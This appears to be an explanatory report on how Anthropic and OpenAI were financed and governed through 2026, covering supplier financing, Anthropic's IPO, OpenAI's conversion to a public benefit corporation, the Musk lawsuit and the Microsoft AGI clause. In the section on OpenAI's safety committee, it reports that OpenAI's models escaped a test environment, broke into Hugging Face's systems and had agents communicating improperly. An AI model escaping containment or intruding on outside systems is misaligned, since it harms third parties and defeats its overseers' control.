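Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invests money on behalf of the country's government. In February 2026, GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The round's investors together received just under 8% of the company. In May, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

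GIC sells neither chips nor cloud services, so its return depends on Anthropic's shares. Its investment is therefore better evidence of the company's value than Amazon's, because Amazon also gains a customer. Investors like GIC can still ask for a great deal. Some that backed OpenAI made part of their money conditional on the company changing its legal structure.

Lenders ask for repayment with interest, and usually for collateral, which is property they can sell if the borrower doesn't pay. In 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone financed a separate company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt. The chips are poor collateral because they soon lose value as newer ones come out. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, therefore guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

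Under the guarantee Smalera described, Broadcom would cover the difference if Anthropic's lease payments fell short and the used chips didn't sell for enough to repay the lenders. In return, Broadcom gets more orders for its chips. Campbell and Pau call the deal risky for Broadcom because it is copying a method Nvidia has used to speed up its own sales but doesn't have Nvidia's "deep pockets". The lenders relied on Anthropic and the chips alone for only about $6 billion, a sixth of the total.

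Broadcom also gives Anthropic credit directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, an Anthropic subsidiary that leases equipment from Broadcom can pay up to $42 billion of its rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes usually carry 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion. Anthropic can't draw the credit as cash and can use it only to get chips from Broadcom.

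### The sale of Anthropic's shares

By the fall of 2026, Anthropic was seeking more money from public investors than any of these groups had provided at once. Bankers and investors had discussed a valuation close to $2 trillion. After technology stocks fell in November, some large investors pushed for about half that, according to Parekh. On November 10, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each.

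Eight days later, Anthropic priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from the company at that price, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees, and existing shareholders received the rest.

Seven companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers outside the public offering. Parekh names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Between them, they design and manufacture chips, make memory and run data centers. They paid the same $83 per share as the public but received nonvoting Class N stock. The placement was conditional on the public sale going ahead, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026).

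Some of the $26 billion may not have been new support. Google already had an option to buy shares alongside the listing, and using it would reduce its promised $20 billion by up to $10 billion.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives the combined total and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it counts shares employees are due to receive or have options to buy. At $78 a share, the company was worth $1.4 trillion with those shares and about $1 trillion without them.

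Anthropic's own proceeds from the two sales came to about $117.6 billion before fees. If its revenue stopped growing, that money and its existing reserves would be just enough to last until the end of 2030. With only the initial $79.4 billion, the company would have run out sooner.

Anthropic could have charged more for the shares in its IPO. They opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). At the closing price, the IPO would have raised nearly $16 billion more.

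The buyers received shares they could sell on any trading day, with a claim on Anthropic's future profits and a minority of the votes. Anthropic had expected to allocate up to 20% of the offering to individual investors, compared with a typical 5% to 10%. Many more people will own the stock without choosing it. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) explains that Nasdaq changed its rules in May to let some very large new listings join the Nasdaq-100 index quickly. Funds that track the index have to buy the stocks in it, and many Americans hold such funds in their retirement accounts.

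### Whether the money goes in circles

Critics say that investments by suppliers make demand for AI look larger than it is. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes this argument about Amazon and Anthropic. A cloud company invests in a lab, and the lab spends the money on the cloud company's services. The spending counts as revenue for the cloud company and makes the lab's business look like one that only the very rich can enter. That impression justifies a higher valuation at the next funding round, and the cycle repeats. An investor that sells computing also has a reason to encourage this spending, which an ordinary investor would press the lab to reduce.

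OpenAI's accounts for 2025 offer some of the best evidence for the charge. Cape Fear Advisors report that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs consisted of payments to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. That was more than the $13 billion OpenAI received from all its customers. About 9% of that revenue came from two of its investors, SoftBank ($867 million) and Microsoft ($303 million). Many other investors were funding OpenAI by then, so Microsoft wasn't simply getting its own money back. But a good part of its sales to OpenAI depended on investors' confidence rather than on revenue from customers.

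The terms of Anthropic's deals also support the charge. Amazon releases money as Anthropic takes more of its capacity, and Broadcom's credit pays only for Broadcom's equipment. The charge fits Broadcom's deals better because Broadcom's credit can pay all of the rent it covers, while Amazon's money can cover at most 30% of what Anthropic must buy. When a seller finances or guarantees the whole purchase, the order shows that the seller believes in its customer, but not that anyone else would have lent the money.

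OpenAI and Anthropic also account for most of the demand. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730 billion of signed computing contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic, though Anthropic's own total is $900.9 billion. If either lab failed to pay, some suppliers would suffer much more than others. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the annual value of Anthropic's commitments is 1.5% of annual revenue for Amazon, 39% for the internet company Akamai, and about 23 times annual revenue for Nscale, a young data center company.

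Grogan is less convincing on valuations. He argues that suppliers set the price of a lab's shares and that later investors use that price as their starting point. He also objects that Amazon valued its stake with its own internal models. Yet outside investors led Anthropic's February round, and the public later paid $83 a share. Amazon's end-of-September estimate for its convertible notes had worked out to $79.44 a share, and Anthropic's own estimate to $70.91. Public investors can overpay too, but Amazon's estimate was no higher than what independent buyers paid.

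Defenders of the deals reply that customers outside the circle are spending more and more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%).

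Mowshowitz found that before its listing Anthropic still had nearly all the money it had raised from investors, so customers must also have paid for most of the computing it had used by then. This is strong evidence about past spending but weaker evidence about who will pay for the commitments Anthropic has signed since, which are much larger than anything it has paid so far.

It is also an answer for Anthropic and not for OpenAI, which spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025.

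### Figures that would tell the two apart

In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes. Most of this revenue is probably not circular, because a business that buys Claude through Amazon is a real customer. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Claude themselves or build it into their products. The marketplace figure doesn't separate those purchases from sales to others, so it doesn't show how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from its own suppliers.

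Anthropic would be in a fairly good position even if all the marketplace revenue were circular. The remaining 52%, about $8.5 billion for the half-year, came from direct customers and would have covered nearly all of the roughly $9.0 billion in compute costs. Some of those customers are startups that may be paying with venture capital, so renewals after their own funding runs out would be better evidence than first purchases.

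If Anthropic started paying Google or Amazon the difference between its actual spending and its minimum, that would be a warning sign that it had ordered more capacity than it needed. In the third quarter it was instead buying extra capacity at high short-term prices. Its machines were not sitting idle, but the shortage may come partly from the labs' own research, which customers don't directly ask for. The split between inference and R&D compute would show how much of the demand comes from people using the models.

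The share of revenue spent on compute may be the most useful figure, because investors can track it every quarter. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were roughly double its revenue in the first half of 2025. They fell to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, as Zinner notes, and Sean puts the figure for the third quarter at 58%. If suppliers' money had been driving the purchases, the share should have stayed high as their investments grew.

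Anthropic now owes $70.7 billion under its commitments for the year to September 2027. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, it would need to take in about $122 billion that year. According to Parekh, its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, so sales would have to average 50% above that level. If they don't, and Anthropic uses financing from Amazon, Google and Broadcom to make the payments, the charge of circularity will be much more justified than it was in 2026.

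## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025. In between, it proposed a more drastic change that it later dropped. Some of its investors wanted it to become a company that could pay them without limit. OpenAI's need for capital is a good explanation for why it removed the limits on investors' profits, but a much weaker one for who controls the company.

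### From donations to capped profits

As a nonprofit, OpenAI could accept donations but could not sell shares. By 2017 its founders were convinced that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted to control the for-profit arm, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. He gave OpenAI $38 million in all, a small part of the $1 billion that donors had pledged. Because the founders decided they needed investors before they had a regulator or a jury to persuade, their decision is better evidence of the need for capital than most of what OpenAI has published since.

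In 2019 OpenAI moved employees and intellectual property into its capped-profit company, which could take investors' money. Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

| What an uncapped stake would have paid | The investor gets | The nonprofit gets |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million (20 times the investment) | $200 million | Nothing |
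| $1 billion (100 times) | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion (500 times) | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap would therefore benefit the nonprofit only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful, and its founders thought AGI might make it that successful. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, who would take less risk.

Investors gained a claim on profits but no say in choosing the directors. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole enterprise, and four years later it tried to remove the chief executive.

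### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board fired Altman, saying it "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI." Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had led a group of employees concerned about how Altman handled safety and commercialization. Altman was also accused of lying and abusive behavior. Brockman and Pachocki resigned the same day. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them.

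Altman returned within five days, after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated negotiations. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

OpenAI's structure formally worked as its founders had designed it. The directors could dismiss Altman without the consent of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion but had no vote on the board. But they couldn't make the dismissal last, because they would have been left governing a company with almost no staff. Money was part of the reason employees were willing to leave. They were about to sell some of their stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and they stood to lose a great deal if it fell apart. Many may also have trusted Altman more than the directors, who explained their decision poorly. We can't tell how much of the pressure came from each motive.

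### The plan to end nonprofit control

The caps were also making it harder to raise money. A cap of 100 times would have mattered little to an investor who bought in at OpenAI's early 2025 valuation of $260 billion, since the company would have had to be worth more than $26 trillion before the cap took effect. Lower caps were a more realistic obstacle. The caps also gave investors from different rounds different kinds of claim, so none of them owned a simple percentage of the company, which is what stock exchanges and large funds are used to.

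In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a shareholder and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others, pointed out that the plan gave the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

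The proposal combined two changes that a company can make separately. Removing the caps would give investors more of the profits. Ending the nonprofit's control would take away its power to dismiss the company's leaders, which it had used a year earlier.

Two state attorneys general were in a position to stop the change. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, where Attorney General Kathy Jennings legally represents the people Delaware nonprofits are supposed to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings began her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan became public. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta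 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI also said it had decided after talks with them and with civic leaders. It kept the rest of its restructuring plan. In a letter to Bonta later that month, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI defended the restructuring and accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

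### Funding that depended on the restructuring

The most direct evidence that investors pushed for the change is a contract that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, signed on March 31, 2025. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms:

- SoftBank would invest up to $40 billion, and could pass up to $10 billion of that on to co-investors.
- It would pay the first $10 billion in April 2025.
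- In December it would pay up to $30 billion more if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and only $10 billion if it had not. In some circumstances OpenAI could have until early 2026.

A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its owners, and OpenAI's included caps on investors' returns. Half of the $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring. That $20 billion was more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025.

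SoftBank also gave a reason for investing that closely matches the argument from capital. It called OpenAI the partner closest to achieving AGI and said "massive computing power" was essential to getting there.

OpenAI met the condition in October. On December 26 SoftBank paid $22.5 billion, co-investors also contributed, and SoftBank's stake rose to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Two months later SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, subject only to "customary closing conditions", according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI could already issue ordinary shares by then, so SoftBank had no further structural change to request.

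The evidence for the October 2024 round, in which OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, is weaker because it comes from a news report rather than a document from one of the parties. Reuters reported at the time that investors received notes that would turn into shares only if OpenAI restructured as a for-profit and removed the cap. This is consistent with what SoftBank published six months later.

SoftBank's published condition required uncapped shares but did not require an end to the nonprofit's control. When SoftBank signed, OpenAI was still planning to end that control. OpenAI dropped the plan within weeks, and SoftBank still paid in full. SoftBank thus accepted a nonprofit choosing the directors, even with tens of billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI may also have welcomed the condition. It already wanted to restructure, and a deadline on which $20 billion depended gave it a strong argument to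 make to the attorneys general.

### Who owns the new company and who controls it

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to KPBS (2025), the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, which made it one of the best-endowed philanthropic organizations in the world. Microsoft received roughly 27%. It gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

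| | Nonprofit, 2015 | Capped-profit company, 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | PBC, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can investors own a stake? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a limit on their returns? | They have none | Yes | No | No |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is the nonprofit's financial claim? | Everything | Whatever exceeds the caps | Shares | 26% of the shares |

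The Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, not from its 26% financial stake. New investors have since diluted that stake to about 22.5% without affecting the Foundation's right to appoint directors. In principle, the Foundation could sell all its shares except the Class N stock and still choose the board.

The Foundation could also give up its control, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever," to relinquish the Class N stock.

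### What Delaware law requires

Delaware law gives a PBC's directors broad freedom to balance stockholders' interests against the company's other obligations. A court will normally accept their decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in June 2026, that is a stake of about $17 billion. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A listing would therefore let far more people sue OpenAI for neglecting its mission, though investors seldom sue a company for putting too much weight on profit.

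A member of the public who owns no shares can't enforce the duty, so the attorneys general's terms matter. They apply to the Foundation as a charity and add obligations that PBC law would not impose on the company.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Neither attorney general objected to the recapitalization, and in return OpenAI made commitments to both. One commitment replaces the balancing duty with a stricter rule on safety and security matters. When deciding these, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

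The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend all of the company's board meetings, and the company must give him the information its directors get.

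The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for decisions including changing the mission, selling the company or its main assets, and issuing new stock that carries a vote for directors, with an exception for acquisitions. Bonta's office gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The notice gives the office time to object but no veto, and a dispute would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Ending the agreement takes the written consent of both sides.

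Eleven months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed each commitment. The group opposed the restructuring, so it is not neutral, but it credited OpenAI on several points.

| Commitment | Not For Private Gain's assessment, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Compliant |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Potentially noncompliant |
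| The company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Potentially noncompliant |
| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
| By late October 2026, a second director besides Kolter serves only on the Foundation's board | Nobody named yet |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | First report not yet published |

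The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Outsiders don't know which models were delayed or for how long, so they can't tell whether the delays hurt OpenAI.

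The doubts about safety decisions arose mainly from OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating in ways they shouldn't as early as May, but it is not public whether anyone told the committee. The incident doesn't prove a breach, since it could have happened even if the directors thought only of the mission. But it is unclear how a committee of part-time directors, with no dedicated staff that outsiders have been able to identify, could have noticed the problem in time.

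A more basic weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. As of September, Kolter was the only Foundation director not on the company's board, so when the Foundation appoints the company's directors, most of the people making the appointments are choosing themselves. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The agreement requires OpenAI to train shared directors every year to keep their duties to the mission separate from private interests, but training doesn't remove the conflict.

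### The dispute over what the charity gave up

OpenAI defends the recapitalization by arguing that its mission needs far more money than donors or investors with capped returns would supply, and that the change left the nonprofit richer. At trial, its lawyers said the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). A charity would have little influence over how AGI turns out if the lab it controlled couldn't afford to stay at the frontier.

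Critics object that the nonprofit already had a claim on most of the wealth AGI might create and exchanged it for a minority stake. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos.

A simplified calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let V be everything OpenAI eventually pays its owners, and let C be the total of all the caps. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would get V − C once the payments exceeded the caps, and nothing before that. With its new stake, it gets 0.26V. The two are equal when

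V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74 ≈ 1.35C

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the caps added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure but would receive $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure but would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either structure if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

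So the change left the Foundation better off if OpenAI becomes just a very large company, but worse off if it builds something that transforms the economy, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover part of that loss. But each new funding round reduces its percentage stake.

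Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but accepts that the Foundation's stake lets it start spending sooner. The Foundation has not spent very fast. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of a stake worth close to $200 billion. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. People who believe AGI is near, as OpenAI's leaders say they do, have little reason to keep the money for later.

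What the nonprofit gave up is hard to price fairly, partly because the main outside bid came from Musk. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. That was about 37% of SoftBank's $260 billion valuation of OpenAI the following month, a larger share than the Foundation later received. But Musk's group would also have gained control, which the Foundation kept. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising, and a judge allowed it to pursue that accusation in court, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

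Critics including Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen think the nonprofit has little real control. Weissman called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try in 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, and Kolter's later testimony about delayed models also counts against Weissman's claim. But the dismissal failed and no one resisted the delays, so the Foundation has yet to win a serious dispute with the company.

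Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave the critics some support in his testimony at the Musk trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part that "ensures safety". That is a reasonable answer about who does the research, but an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can stop the PBC's releases.

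### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in California state court in February 2024, long before the recapitalization, and filed a new suit in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the purpose for which he had given his $38 million. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. In August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed three of his claims, including two for racketeering, but allowed the charitable trust claim to proceed.

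Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to give the Foundation as much as $150 billion. In April, shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) complained that he had just added remedies he had "previously repudiated" and on which neither side had gathered evidence.

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its employees and intellectual property into the for-profit company. They said OpenAI had given up on safety and on sharing its technology openly after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk himself had supported a for-profit subsidiary and that his donations came without conditions. They said he was suing to hurt a competitor of xAI, which he had founded about a year and a half before filing the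 case.

On May 18, 2026, the jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

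Musk exaggerates how technical the verdict against him was. The jury concluded that he had known about the conduct he complained of for more than three years before he sued, meaning since 2021 or earlier. By then OpenAI had publicly announced both the capped-profit company and Microsoft's first investment. A donor who objects to such a change is supposed to do so before others have spent years and billions of dollars relying on it.

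The verdict did not decide whether the Foundation received a fair price in October 2025, and the attorneys general can still go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy" about doing so.

### Plans to go public

OpenAI announced its confidential filing for a stock market listing on June 8, 2026, three weeks after the verdict, because it expected the news to leak, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* that the banks for the listing were Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. A confidential filing lets a company show regulators a draft prospectus before the public sees its accounts.

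The IPO date has since moved back. By the end of June, Altman was reportedly considering a delay to 2027 to wait for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In November, Brockman told a conference that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026), published on December 1, narrows the timing to the first half of that year.

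Meanwhile, OpenAI has had some difficulty raising private money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped, and it cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Nonprofit control is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak demand, because Anthropic had just raised several times as much while giving its new shareholders little say in how the company is run.

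When OpenAI goes public, the preferred shares that SoftBank negotiated in 2025 will automatically convert to common stock. The Foundation's rights would not change automatically. OpenAI would generally need the Foundation's written approval to sell public shares that carry a vote for directors, and weakening the Foundation's Class N rights would also require notice to Bonta's office. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the safety committee's contractual powers, will survive the listing. Almost all the Foundation directors who would have to defend them also sit on the board of the company seeking to list.

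## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

From 2019, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft could keep using the older systems but would have no claim on the new one. The companies rewrote this AGI clause more than once and dropped it in April 2026.

| Version | Who would decide | Test for AGI | What Microsoft would lose | Source of the terms |
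|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Any right to AGI | Contract shown at the Musk trial, and OpenAI's own description |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board | The same, plus the ability to earn early investors about $100 billion | Access to later models, by most accounts | Press reports of unpublished documents |
| October 2025 | An expert panel, once OpenAI had declared AGI | Unpublished | Exclusivity, research methods and its share of revenue | Joint announcement |
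| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing | Joint announcement |

### A license that stopped short of AGI

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for computing power but "would mean changing our focus," so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. Microsoft would help pay for the work leading up to AGI, and the nonprofit would decide who could use AGI itself.

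The announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The 36-page contract instead used the Charter's definition almost word for word, as *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported during the trial. The contract's definition required autonomy, so a program that had mastered physics, law and medicine but needed constant supervision would have met only the announcement's definition.

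The six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had "attained AGI", according to an OpenAI description quoted by VentureBeat. Siegler says they were to consult Microsoft, and calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest because the board's ruling would determine what its own company owed Microsoft.

Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft also expected to earn most of its money from sales of Azure, its cloud service, if OpenAI succeeded, as its finance chief, Amy Hood, noted in a July 2019 email. GeekWire found the email among more than 200 documents from the Musk case.

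OpenAI had little to gain from declaring AGI in those years. Declaring it would have kept the new system from Microsoft, but OpenAI still needed Microsoft's money and computers to build the next one. Declaring AGI made sense only if the system was valuable enough to replace that support, either by earning money or by attracting other investors. In a 2023 passage quoted by Willison, the columnist Matt Levine imagined such a case, in which the board pays investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity.

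The more products Microsoft built on OpenAI's models, including its Copilot software, the more it stood to lose if a declaration of AGI ended its access to future models. It would therefore have had reason to dispute almost any declaration. But if the contract left the decision to the board, Microsoft would probably have had to persuade a court that the directors had misapplied the definition or acted in bad faith, which is harder than showing that they were wrong.

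### The $100 billion threshold

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the test for AGI reportedly became much harder to meet. The Information later obtained documents that OpenAI had given investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, that year's agreement said OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to pass both tests. Neither company has published the agreement.

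Evidence from the trial makes the figure plausible. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion in returns on its OpenAI investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is about seven times the $13 billion it had put in. The two numbers are close enough to suggest they came from similar calculations, although one is a target and the other a contractual maximum.

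If the reports are right, Microsoft would lose its rights at roughly the point when OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed. That protects Microsoft's investment well, but it has little to do with keeping AGI from being used commercially. A system could surpass people at nearly all work and still not count as AGI because competition kept its price, and therefore OpenAI's profits, too low. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so the profit threshold was probably many years away.

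The word "ability" in the phrase about generating the profits left room for dispute. The reports mention no deadline or forecasting method. If OpenAI's systems had earned $10 billion a year, OpenAI could have argued in the first year that they were able to generate $100 billion, given ten years. Microsoft could have replied that competitors would overtake them long before then, but it would have been in the odd position of arguing that a company it partly owned was worth less than the company believed.

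Accounts of this period conflict on how much Microsoft stood to lose. One of The Information's sources said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, apparently including AGI. A later article in The Information called an AGI declaration by OpenAI's board "the only risk" to Microsoft's access through 2030, and GeekWire reports that such a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models. The later accounts are more convincing because they agree with what Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said under oath in 2026.

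### Microsoft's consent and its price

By December 2024 OpenAI was discussing whether to remove the clause so that Microsoft would keep investing after AGI. The clause was originally meant to prevent the commercial use of such a powerful technology, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report. Altman said at a conference that OpenAI had not expected to need such large investments, and that if it had known, "we would have picked a different structure."

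Changing that structure required Microsoft's agreement. Under the 2019 partnership terms, major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Microsoft executive Michael Wetter testified that this approval right covered the 2025 recapitalization. GeekWire notes that the court documents are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims, but Wetter's testimony is Microsoft's own account of its rights. Microsoft had considerable bargaining power because OpenAI needed the recapitalization to receive SoftBank's full investment.

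Declaring AGI was one of the few threats OpenAI could make in return. According to Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, the talks became so hostile that OpenAI reportedly considered an antitrust complaint. The title is Nadella's phrase for companies claiming to have reached an AGI milestone. He may well have meant it, but it also suited Microsoft, which stood to lose its access if such a claim were taken seriously. That August, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term," a remark The Decoder recalled when the two companies made AGI the basis of their next contract.

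In that contract, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft divided the technology into parts:

- Microsoft got rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, though not to OpenAI's consumer hardware.
- It kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, did not count as research, so a verdict would not affect its rights to them.
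- Its license stayed exclusive until AGI. So did Azure's position as the only cloud offering OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their software.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

The deal also included OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment and left Microsoft free to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

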